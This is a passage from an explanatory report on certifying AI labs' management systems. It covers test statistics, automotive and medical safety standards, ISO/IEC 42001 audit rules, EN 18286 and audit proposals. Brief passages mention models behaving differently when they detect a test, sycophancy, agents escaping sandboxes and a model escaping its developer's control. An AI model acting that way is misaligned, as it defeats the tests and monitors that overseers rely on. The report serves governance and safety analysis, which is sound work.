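The bound is an upper limit, so the true number of failures could be zero. Whether 30,000 failures would be alarming also depends on the type of failure. A lab could tolerate 30,000 rude answers, but not 30,000 sets of working instructions for making a pathogen. To lower the bound to one failure, the lab would have to run three times as many tests as there are uses.

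Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If a lab asks 100 questions 100 times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, the lab learns no more from those 10,000 tests than it would from 100. The bound is then 3%, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the lab recognises every failure it sees. If graders notice only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With 10,000 tests and graders who notice one failure in ten, the lab can't exclude 300,000 failures. The fraction d is likely to be very low for a behaviour that nobody is looking for. As d approaches zero the bound becomes useless, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this.

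Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of uses are long, emotional conversations and the lab tests only short factual questions. Its 10,000 clean results are no evidence about that 1%, in which the model could fail every time. The upper bound on the failure rate across all uses is then about 1.03% (1% plus 0.03% of the remainder), or just over a million failures. Tests are also less representative if a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a likely test, as some of Anthropic's models did, even when the questions are realistic.

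OpenAI's checks fell short on both recognition and resemblance. By the company's account, its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch the sycophancy. The A/B test resembled normal use much better because it used real people, but it lacked the right signals to detect the problem. A larger A/B test would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update.

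### How carmakers deal with unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard written partly to address failures that nobody planned for, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448. A driver-assistance system can cause a crash with no component broken, for example because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The standard covers hazards from incomplete specifications and from the limits of what a system can do, and notes that such hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning. A draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), states that an insufficient specification "can be either known or unknown" at a given point in a system's life.

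The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Known scenarios | Unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2: evaluate the risk of each and modify the system if it is too high | Area 3: show by testing that the remaining risk is low enough |

Area 3 has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001, whose risk assessment deals only with risks an organisation has identified. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) go through the requirements clause by clause. A manufacturer must show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets its acceptance criteria, and its tests must cover a representative range of possible scenarios. Before release, it must also define a process for monitoring cars on the road for hazards it missed.

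Testers try to move scenarios from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous) by finding them. If they estimate that the chance of meeting another unknown one is small enough, they can accept the remaining risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to a machine-learning component of an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that might stop the car for no reason. The acceptance criterion, drawn from traffic statistics, is that unnecessary braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The average distance between these collisions is the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of collisions.

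The 3/n rule then gives how far the test cars must drive. If human drivers caused one such collision every 10 million kilometres (an invented figure), the test cars would have to cover about 30 million kilometres without an unnecessary stop. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would need three years. For an accident that happens once in 200 million kilometres, the same fleet would need 60 years.

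Betschinske and colleagues confirm that this approach becomes infeasible at higher levels of automation. They reviewed the known ways to reduce the amount of driving, and none could fully replace it. The finding is fairly convincing because the work was funded by a company in the Continental group, which makes automated driving systems and would presumably benefit from less test driving.

The standard has other critics. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes manufacturers can write complete enough specifications before they deploy a car. That assumption would be much harder to justify for a general-purpose model,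 whose users may ask it for almost anything.

A lab that copied ISO 21448 would have some advantages over a carmaker. It can run a million tests without building a test fleet, and a popular model produces evidence from real use within hours. But an engineer can easily recognise unnecessary braking and use traffic statistics as a benchmark for it. Labs have no such benchmark for flattery, because nobody knows how often human advisers flatter people into bad decisions. The standard also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which are much of what labs worry about.

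The car industry's monitoring may be the easiest part to borrow. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention recording when a driver unexpectedly takes over or an emergency system reacts. These events show that something went wrong, even if nobody had anticipated the failure. A lab could similarly record when users abandon a task or staff stop an agent, then have people read a sample of those cases. This monitoring might miss sycophancy, because the users affected are often pleased.

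### Searching without a list

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for unknown risks before release through open-ended red teaming. In red teaming, people attack or probe a model to find its weaknesses, usually in categories the lab chose in advance. In the open-ended version, staff and outside experts systematically explore the model for new hazards without preset categories. They have enough time and access to do this properly, and the lab commits not to suppress what the outsiders find.

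They give the example of context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A lab might assess the risk of biological weapons by testing what a model learned in training. But a model that can read very long documents may help an attacker who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The lab would miss this risk however often it repeated the test. Once a red team has pointed it out, the lab has to revise its account of how the harm could happen, and possibly its thresholds.

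The proposal builds in double-loop learning before anyone has been hurt. Campos and colleagues place the search in the training phase and say that significant findings should lead the lab to update its risk models, its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. Experts would examine findings in stages and analyze those that prove serious more thoroughly.

A lab could adopt open-ended red teaming as part of its risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001. An auditor could then check who took part, how long they had and whether their findings changed anything, but not whether they had found everything. Open-ended red teaming has no natural stopping point, and people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things. In April 2025, OpenAI's in-house experts were doing something similar and sensed a problem, but didn't identify it.

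Few labs have promised to search in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 signalled that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but none described a search intended to find them.

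These scores have limitations. Both papers come from SaferAI, and Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own proposal. They also cover only written commitments. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but earned no credit for it, because its framework didn't promise to continue it. Anthropic has since replaced the version of the framework they assessed, which dates from May 2025. Still, an auditor checking a lab against its own requirements can use only the written ones, so the gap matters even if some labs do the work anyway.

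### What researchers have not yet solved

Better techniques for identifying risks would help, but the field lacks some basic ones, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February 2026 review from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In it, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues examine the methods that other industries use and what goes wrong when labs apply them to frontier models.

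Engineers in chemical plants, for instance, take each property of a process, such as pressure, and ask what would happen if there were "more", "less" or "no" pressure. Asking what would happen if a chatbot were "more" agreeable would readily identify sycophancy. But someone would first have to list agreeableness as a property, and there is no complete list for a general-purpose model. The technique also examines one property at a time, whereas OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes had caused the problem. Ziosi and colleagues write that existing techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly, and they class this as an unsolved problem.

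Fishbone diagrams, which work backwards from an event to its possible causes, have a similar weakness. Campos and colleagues recommend them for the early sorting of red-team findings. The Oxford review cites a warning from Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett that the diagrams don't suit risks with non-linear interactions. Published lists of AI risks reduce blind spots, but Koessler and Schuett caution that the lists can seem complete when they aren't.

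Past incidents are an incomplete guide too. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they contain the cases that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most serious. They also can't include events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues therefore list how to systematically identify unprecedented events as another open problem.

Labs' frameworks also focus on what a model can do and give less attention to what happens after release, including which tools it can use, how customers configure it and how people interact with it. Many harms emerge only when other companies build a model into their products, and by then the developer has usually finished its assessment. OpenAI was slow to notice that people were relying on ChatGPT for personal advice, even though ChatGPT was its own product. A lab that sells its model to thousands of other companies can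 see much less of how people use it.

The review sets out problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. Two of its many authors also worked on the SaferAI papers, so its agreement with them is not fully independent. It still matters for certification, because an auditor can reasonably fault a lab for neglecting an established method, but no established method exists yet for unforeseen failures.

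### When the first case is too late

The cycle can handle a failure once it has happened, because the lab can then add the behaviour to its risk register, write a test for it and check every later model. OpenAI did roughly this with sycophancy. An audited management system would add some assurance that the lab was still running the new test two years later, after the staff who remembered the incident had left.

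When a lab learns this way, the failure keeps harming people until the lab stops it. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day and a failure harms someone once in every million uses, or 100 people a day. OpenAI took about five days from the start of its rollout to the end of the rollback. In five days, the failure would harm about 500 people. If it went unnoticed for three months, it would harm about 9,000.

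Staged releases reduce these numbers, since a failure that reaches 1% of users harms a hundredth as many people per day as one that reaches everyone. But a small release helps only if the lab can see the failure in the results. The April A/B test was a small release, but its results didn't reveal the failure and made OpenAI more confident.

Learning from the first case works badly when nobody notices it, as happened at the organisations that Claude broke into. It also fails when a lab can't withdraw the model, for example because it has published the weights and can't recall the copies. OpenAI could restore the old version because it ran ChatGPT on computers it controlled.

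Some failures would be too harmful to allow even once. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. If a model helped someone release an engineered pathogen, or permanently escaped its developer's control, the harm could be irreversible or global, and the industry might have no comparable chance to learn. Clause 10.2 would still require the lab to find the cause, but a system that improves mainly by responding to failures should not be the main defence against such harms.

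A lab can sometimes learn about a new kind of failure from a case elsewhere. The annex to ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control for collecting and analysing information about threats, which a lab could extend to failures at other labs. For example, other developers can use OpenAI's detailed account of the sycophancy episode to add a test without first making the same mistake. Near misses, such as an agent escaping a sandbox without doing damage, can also alert a lab to dangers it had not imagined, which is a reason to investigate them as ISO 45001 requires. However, a harmless failure may not precede a serious one.

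## Can a management system be certified when its product is a learned model?

Certification bodies already certify labs' management systems. The certificate covers the organisation, not the behaviour of its models. An auditor can check whether a lab assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its results without knowing what its models will do. Labs have therefore obtained certificates even though there is no established method for finding unforeseen failures, but the lack of such a method limits what a customer can conclude from a certificate.

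### What the labs' certificates cover

A certificate covers only the activities within its scope. The table shows how six companies describe the scope of their certificates in announcements and compliance pages, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Certificates | Scope, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | For 42001, its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks |
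| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | Business versions of ChatGPT and the service through which developers use its models |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Google Cloud and Workspace services, including the Gemini assistant |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | For 42001, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Security Copilot and models offered through Azure AI Foundry |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | For 42001, four services at first: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
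| IBM | ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system behind its Granite family of models |

Most of these scopes list products. Textract reads text from scanned documents and Transcribe turns speech into text, so the AWS certificate covers tools whose risks have little in common with those of a frontier model. IBM's scope comes closest to model development because it lists the models themselves.

A certificate whose scope names a product may also cover the training behind it, but a customer can't assume so. This matters because many of the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during tests and internal exercises. A certificate limited to a company's business chatbot would be fairly good evidence of how the company handles customers' files, but weak evidence of what its experimental agents can access.

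ISO/IEC 42001 lets the lab set the scope, but the rules for certification bodies give auditors some leverage. According to the text NABCB reproduces, ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". An auditor could reasonably argue that training is a significant process for a chatbot, and the lab might reply that the AI system is the finished service. The rule doesn't settle this disagreement, and outsiders would see only the resulting scope.

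The scope of certification is harder to define when one company sells another's model. AWS's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the risk assessment to cover connections to services that lie partly outside the scope, so AWS would have to consider its dependence on those developers, but AWS's auditors would not visit Anthropic to see how Claude was trained.

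Anyone can ask a certification body for a client's certification status, scope and standard, although the client can have access limited in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. The answer is a better guide to what is certified than a logo on the company's website, especially since scopes change.

### What a certificate may say about a model

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), includes a template for the certificate. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors used and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

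The general rules for management-system certificates already prohibited a certified company from putting the certification body's mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms. A mark on a chatbot's login screen could easily suggest that. A company may state in the information accompanying a product that its management system is certified, provided the statement names the company, the standard and the certification body and doesn't imply that the product is certified.

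Alder, the stricter of the two invented labs, could therefore write that a named firm had certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but not that its agent was "ISO 42001 certified". If it made the second claim, the certification body would have to act, and could demand a correction, suspend the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court. A certified company must also keep the certification mark off laboratory test reports, so a lab should probably not put the mark next to published results from its tests for dangerous capabilities.

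These rules are clear, but they bind only the certified company and the certification body. A journalist or a reseller can still call a model certified, and many readers won't know that the certificate covers the company's management system rather than the model.

A certificate can be indirectly connected to a model's behaviour. One aim of an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 is to determine that the lab has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If Alder adopted "sandbox escapes in fewer than 1% of test runs" as one of those objectives, its auditors would have to establish whether the model had met that target.

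This is an advantage over an audit that looks only at procedures, but it depends on Alder choosing to set such an objective. Another lab could choose "complete all scheduled safety tests" instead, and achieve it with a model that failed most of them. The certificate doesn't have to list the objectives, so a customer couldn't use it to tell the two labs apart. The rules allow auditors to rerun the tests but don't require it.

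The certificate also doesn't show that a lab obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system can ensure that the lab meets its legal requirements, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 says that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

### What the auditors know and what they can see

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor, as NABCB lists them:

| Area | Minimum for each auditor |
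|---|---|
| Education | Professional education or training equivalent to university level |
| Work | Four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work on AI |
| Audit training | 24 hours |
| Audit practice | Ten audit days or three management-system audits within the past five years |

One year of AI-related work is a weak requirement for auditing a frontier lab, because an auditor could meet it by working on software that detects credit-card fraud. The certification body must also make sure that the team as a whole understands the client's technical area, but the standard's examples of technical areas are as broad as natural language processing, which includes both spam filters and frontier models. The minimum qualifications don't include experience of testing a model that might recognise that it is being tested.

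The certification body can add a technical expert, who advises the auditors but can't act as an auditor. This would help at a frontier lab, where the expert could explain why a test result was unreliable and the auditor could then record a nonconformity. The person who makes the final decision on the certificate can have less specialized knowledge, as long as someone else with the full qualifications has reviewed the audit report.

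The standard also allows for a shortage of experienced audit team leaders. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication (2025), three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough. Someone who has led only information security audits could therefore lead the audit of a lab's AI management system.

Impartiality rules make the shortage worse. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. It also can't contract the audit out to another firm. Someone who has advised a lab on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing it. The rules are sensible, but in a small field they exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best.

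Even a well-qualified audit team may not see everything. Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any relevant material is too confidential or sensitive to show. The standard's examples include source code, raw data and records of how well controls work. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants suitable access.

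A lab has good reasons to withhold some things, such as model weights or the details of a test for help with biological weapons. But if it withheld the transcripts of its agents' internal work, auditors could not check for themselves whether the monitor had missed anything. They could still read the monitoring procedure, interview the staff who run it and count the alerts. Certification bodies might disagree about whether that is enough, and a body that insists on more access risks losing the client to one that doesn't. The certificate does not have to mention what the lab withheld.

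The results of the audit are confidential too. The lab receives a written report, and the certification body may not disclose information about the lab without the lab's written consent, except where the rules or the law require it. The public can learn that a certificate exists, what it covers and which version of the Statement of Applicability it refers to, but has no right to see that statement, the number of nonconformities or the evidence that the lab corrected them.

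Auditors must keep their findings confidential even when those findings are alarming. If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. The response can include changing the audit plan or ending the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives auditors no general duty to warn a regulator or the public, so unless a law requires disclosure, the lab and the certification body may be the only ones told.

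### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

Bodies that certify products, processes and services work to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, according to CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*. A firm can certify both management systems and products, but its accreditation for management systems doesn't qualify it to certify products.

A product certifier needs a requirement, a way to test whether the product meets it, and some assurance that later copies match the one tested. That assurance is easier to get for a learned model than for a kettle. Kettles from the same factory differ slightly, but copies of a model's weights can be identical, which a simple computer check will confirm.

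The other two are much harder. The same weights can behave differently with new standing instructions, a different filter or access to a web browser, so the certifier would have to specify the model's instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights. It would also need an agreed limit for each kind of harm, which rarely exists, and a test that represented what users would ask. A certificate could accurately state that a particular version, with particular tools and instructions, had passed a particular test on a particular date. That would be useful to a customer with a narrow task, but it would not establish that the model was safe for everything else people might use it for.

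A certificate for a single model would also expire quickly. Anthropic released seven models in its first certified year, and each would have needed its own. Certifying the organisation is attractive because the certificate stays valid when a new model is released, but only because it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular model.

### Why the EU wrote another standard

The European Union's AI Act regulates products, setting requirements for each high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. JRC explains that technical standards supply concrete ways of meeting these requirements, as in other EU product law. Article 17 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the Act, and the European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for this purpose instead.

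Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) set out the differences in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. All three work on AI certification at BSI, which publishes standards and audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

| Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, in their assessment |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the organisation can choose |
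| Procedures for managing data | Controls the organisation can choose |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing equivalent |

The freedom to choose controls is a large part of the problem, because a legal duty to manage data properly can't be optional.

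EN 18286 also defines quality differently from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management. In ISO 9000, quality depends on how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, it depends on regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that pleased employers by quickly rejecting older applicants would fail the EN 18286 definition, though someone who read ISO 9000 carelessly might consider it high quality.

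The new standard has two layers. The first covers management responsibility, planning, support and improvement, and overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. The second covers each AI system from design to retirement, and each system has its own requirements, tests, technical file, monitoring and incident reports. Naderi and colleagues compare this layer to ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. They conclude that "a pure organizational MSS [management-system standard] cannot carry Article 17 alone".

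A company might sell one system for ranking job applicants and another for assessing credit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could examine the company's general testing process and a sample of records. An EN 18286 auditor would expect evidence for both systems. If the company had tested only the credit system properly, the omission would be much easier to find under EN 18286 and harder for the company to justify.

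Their argument is convincing, although BSI would gain from selling companies a second certification. The Commission, which does not share that interest, reached a similar view of ISO/IEC 42001, and readers can easily verify the missing duties by comparing the standard with the Act.

EN 18286 still doesn't certify a product. Naderi and colleagues say it is neither a product conformity assessment nor a risk management system. A company with a complete technical file can fail to notice a harmful behaviour in its model, as can one with a good general process.

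EU law adds a direct check for some products. When AI forms part of a medical device that already needs outside assessment, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national government) reviews the quality management system, the technical documentation, the models and the datasets. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no duty to do.

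### The legal status of EN 18286

CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy. The European Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the citation took effect on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

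The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will assume that a provider of a high-risk system who follows the standard meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. They can still act if they have evidence of a breach. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption.

The benefit is mostly in the future. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the main rules for high-risk systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The other harmonised standards, including those for risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still under development in October 2026. A provider is meant to bring these together through its quality management system, so a company that adopts EN 18286 today has the framework but not yet the European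 standards for much of what goes into it.

The standard is much less useful for general-purpose models, the AI Act's category for the models that frontier labs train. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* reproduces its scope, which primarily covers organisations that supply high-risk systems. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but European Parliament Research found that the Commission had not yet requested any. The Commission instead points labs to a voluntary code of practice, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

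A lab would be part of the standard's main audience if it sold its own high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, but its duties for the underlying model would remain separate. It could have excellent documentation for the hiring tool and still have no harmonised standard to follow when testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

A clause-by-clause review by Naderi and colleagues suggests that a lab could voluntarily apply much of EN 18286 to its models. For providers outside the high-risk category, they judged about 47% of the standard fully assessable and another 37% usable after reinterpretation. The remaining 16% loses its meaning because it refers to legal duties that those providers don't have.

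The requirements for verifying and validating each system still apply in full, and they would be valuable at a lab. Those for technical documentation and monitoring after sale are among the parts that lose their meaning, so the lab would have to write its own. It would also have to define "quality" itself, without the regulatory requirements that normally do so. Without a definition, they warn, the certified property "collapses toward an empty statement". But by supplying one, the lab would again be choosing the standard by which others judged it.

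### Approving a model's changes in advance

Medical regulators have had to decide how to handle products that keep changing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain their software regularly. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out changes the FDA has approved in advance without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

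The manufacturer submits the plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again, provided it follows the approved method.

The plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and to release the retrained version if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in an agreed set of test images. If it detects fewer, the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use and record the failure. Using the software to look for tumours would be a different purpose, so it would need a new application.

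Suppose the approved software begins to miss strokes in patients with a certain metal implant, which nobody had considered. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a fix that the plan doesn't describe. If the fix could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the FDA has to review it first. The manufacturer must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and may have to correct or recall the product. It therefore has to go back to the regulator after an unforeseen failure, whereas under clause 10.2 the lab can investigate, choose a remedy and continue on its own.

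If every such fix has to go back for review, patients may have to wait for a better version. At a frontier lab, the delay could be dangerous if the fix were a filter to stop an attack already under way. A similar scheme for AI would need to let labs restrict or withdraw a model immediately and require outside approval only for changes that expand what the model can do.

The FDA also requires manufacturers to run a quality management system, and since February 2026 its rule has incorporated ISO 13485. But it doesn't accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspections, and it treats the management system and the safety of the device as separate requirements.

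The harder problem in borrowing this approach is that the stroke software has one task, a known group of patients and a right answer for each scan, while a general-purpose model has no equivalent of these. A lab could write a workable plan for a narrow use, such as summarising insurance claims, or for routine retraining that stayed within agreed limits on dangerous capabilities. But it could not describe in advance every change in behaviour that retraining might bring, so the plan would work only if it automatically excluded any unexpected new capability.

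### When a planned safeguard causes the harm

A system can fail when it meets a situation its designers had not prepared it for, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

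Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable safeguard, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. An auditor reviewing Cruise's risk register could have found the risk of a collision, the safeguard against a second one and test results showing that the cars pulled over as intended. Although ISO/IEC 42001 did not exist until two months later, a certificate based on such records would have been correct about the management system. But the records would have included the risk of a person being trapped under the car only if someone had thought of that possibility.

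An impact assessment might have helped if the assessors had asked whom the safeguard itself could hurt. Labs could ask the same about their own safeguards. For example, automatically retrying failed tasks may make an agent more reliable in most cases but more harmful when the failure was a sign that it should stop.

Cruise also needed state permits to operate on public roads. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permits for driverless cars because it judged that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. The permits had not prevented the accident, and neither the DMV nor Cruise had foreseen it. But the DMV could take the cars off the road without first identifying a clause that Cruise's management system had failed to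 meet.

### Auditing what a lab claims

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal from the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), calls for auditing frontier developers more directly. Independent auditors would verify labs' claims about safety and security, and evaluate both their systems and their practices against relevant standards. They would have secure access to information that the public can't see.

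The proposal defines four assurance levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't distinguish between a lab that gave its auditors full access and one that withheld a good deal. A published assurance level would show customers how thorough the audit was.

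This kind of audit doesn't depend on an approved plan as the FDA's does, so the effect of an unforeseen failure would depend on what the lab had claimed. Suppose Alder claimed that its agents could not leave their sandbox. A single escape by an unexpected route would prove the claim false, and the auditors would have to withdraw their support for it. If Alder had claimed only that its agents stayed inside in 2,000 specified tests, the claim would still be true after the same escape. Labs have an incentive to make narrow claims, so auditors would also need to assess whether the claims were broad enough to matter.

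AVERI's auditors could not suspend a model unless a law or contract gave them that power. The more demanding levels also require methods that don't fully exist yet, since nobody can reliably tell whether a model is behaving well because it detects signs of a test. The proposal is still better suited to the question most customers have, because it examines the model as well as the company.

### How much should a certificate reassure a customer?

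The best argument for certifying management systems is that certification, unlike a lab's own safety report, brings in an outsider. An auditor with no stake in the next release reads the records, interviews the staff and can refuse to certify. Knowing that an auditor is coming may also lead a lab to assign a neglected risk to someone or finish an overdue review.

Certificates also give customers and labs a common vocabulary. A bank comparing two labs can ask each for its Statement of Applicability, its open nonconformities and the date of its last management review, and both labs will know what the bank means. Without a shared standard, each lab could describe its safety work in its own terms, which would make gaps harder to spot. The work done for certification also helps with legal compliance, because ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps heavily with the first layer of EN 18286.

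The main argument against certification is false reassurance, because a customer who sees "ISO 42001" may believe that somebody has tested the model. How much a certificate should change the customer's mind depends on how often labs with poor safeguards also obtain one. Suppose half of all labs have adequate safeguards and 95% of those obtain a certificate. The table gives the chance that a certified lab has adequate safeguards.

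| Share of inadequate labs that also obtain a certificate | Chance that a certified lab is adequate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

In the first row, the certificate raises the customer's confidence that a lab is adequate only from 50% to 54%. The absence of a certificate is more informative. Only 5% of adequate labs lack one, compared with 20% of inadequate labs, so an uncertified lab has a 20% chance of being adequate. These figures are invented, and whether certified organisations perform better has to be judged on evidence from other fields. But the figures suggest that a customer could reasonably require a certificate even though they would learn little from seeing one.

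A customer can ask the lab for details that the public certificate leaves out. The most useful are probably the exact scope, any objectives about the model's behaviour and a list of what the auditors could not see. The lab is free to share all three, and a refusal would be a reason for caution.

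## Has certification improved security or safety in other fields?

A certificate would be more informative if certified organisations had fewer accidents and breaches than others. This is hard to measure because organisations choose whether to seek certificates, and those that do may already be better run, which can distort the comparison.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Year before certification | Year after | Change |
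|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that obtain a certificate | 4.0 | 2.8 | −30% |
| Similar firms that don't | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

In the second year, the certified firms have 38% fewer injuries than the other firms. But they already had 20% fewer before they were certified, and injuries were falling at the other firms too. After allowing for both, certification might explain a reduction of about 22% (1 − 0.7/0.9). Even that could be too high, for instance if the firms that sought certificates also hired better safety managers that year and would have improved anyway.

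### ISO/IEC 27001 and data breaches

Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 itself is limited, and most published research measures things that are easier to measure than breaches. To estimate whether certification reduces breaches, researchers would need to follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones for several years, counting breaches the same way at both. But companies don't disclose every breach, and those with good monitoring notice more of them, so certification could make a company's record look worse by improving its monitoring.

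Studies of certification often use share prices as the outcome. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found a positive, statistically significant stock market reaction. Such studies handle selection fairly well for this purpose, because they compare each company's share price with the price expected without the announcement. But they measure what investors think a certificate is worth. The price may rise because the company can now win customers who insist on a certificate, even if its security is no better.

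*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) looked at market reactions to certification under both ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme. Companies don't need ISO/IEC 27001 to bid for government contracts, so access to those contracts is less likely to explain any reaction to it. But private customers can still require it, and the study again measures share prices rather than security.

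Certificates may also protect a company's reputation when its security fails. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that a certificate from an independent body softened investors' negative reactions to a data breach. If real investors react the same way, a certificate reduces what a breach costs the company and so weakens its incentive to prevent one.

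Some of the evidence for certification comes from firms that profit from it. PECB, which sells training and certification, reported that none of the companies in the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. This is weak evidence, because only about 24,000 certificates existed worldwide at the end of 2014. If 5% of the companies large enough to suffer such a breach were certified, and certification had no effect, a list of 20 breaches would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no certified company. The comparison also doesn't account for how well certified companies were run before they sought a certificate.

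### Equifax

Two years later, in 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that was certified. It was one of the largest breaches on record. Equifax's former chief executive told Congress that its IT team had learned of a software flaw on 9 March and had 48 hours to repair it, but didn't.

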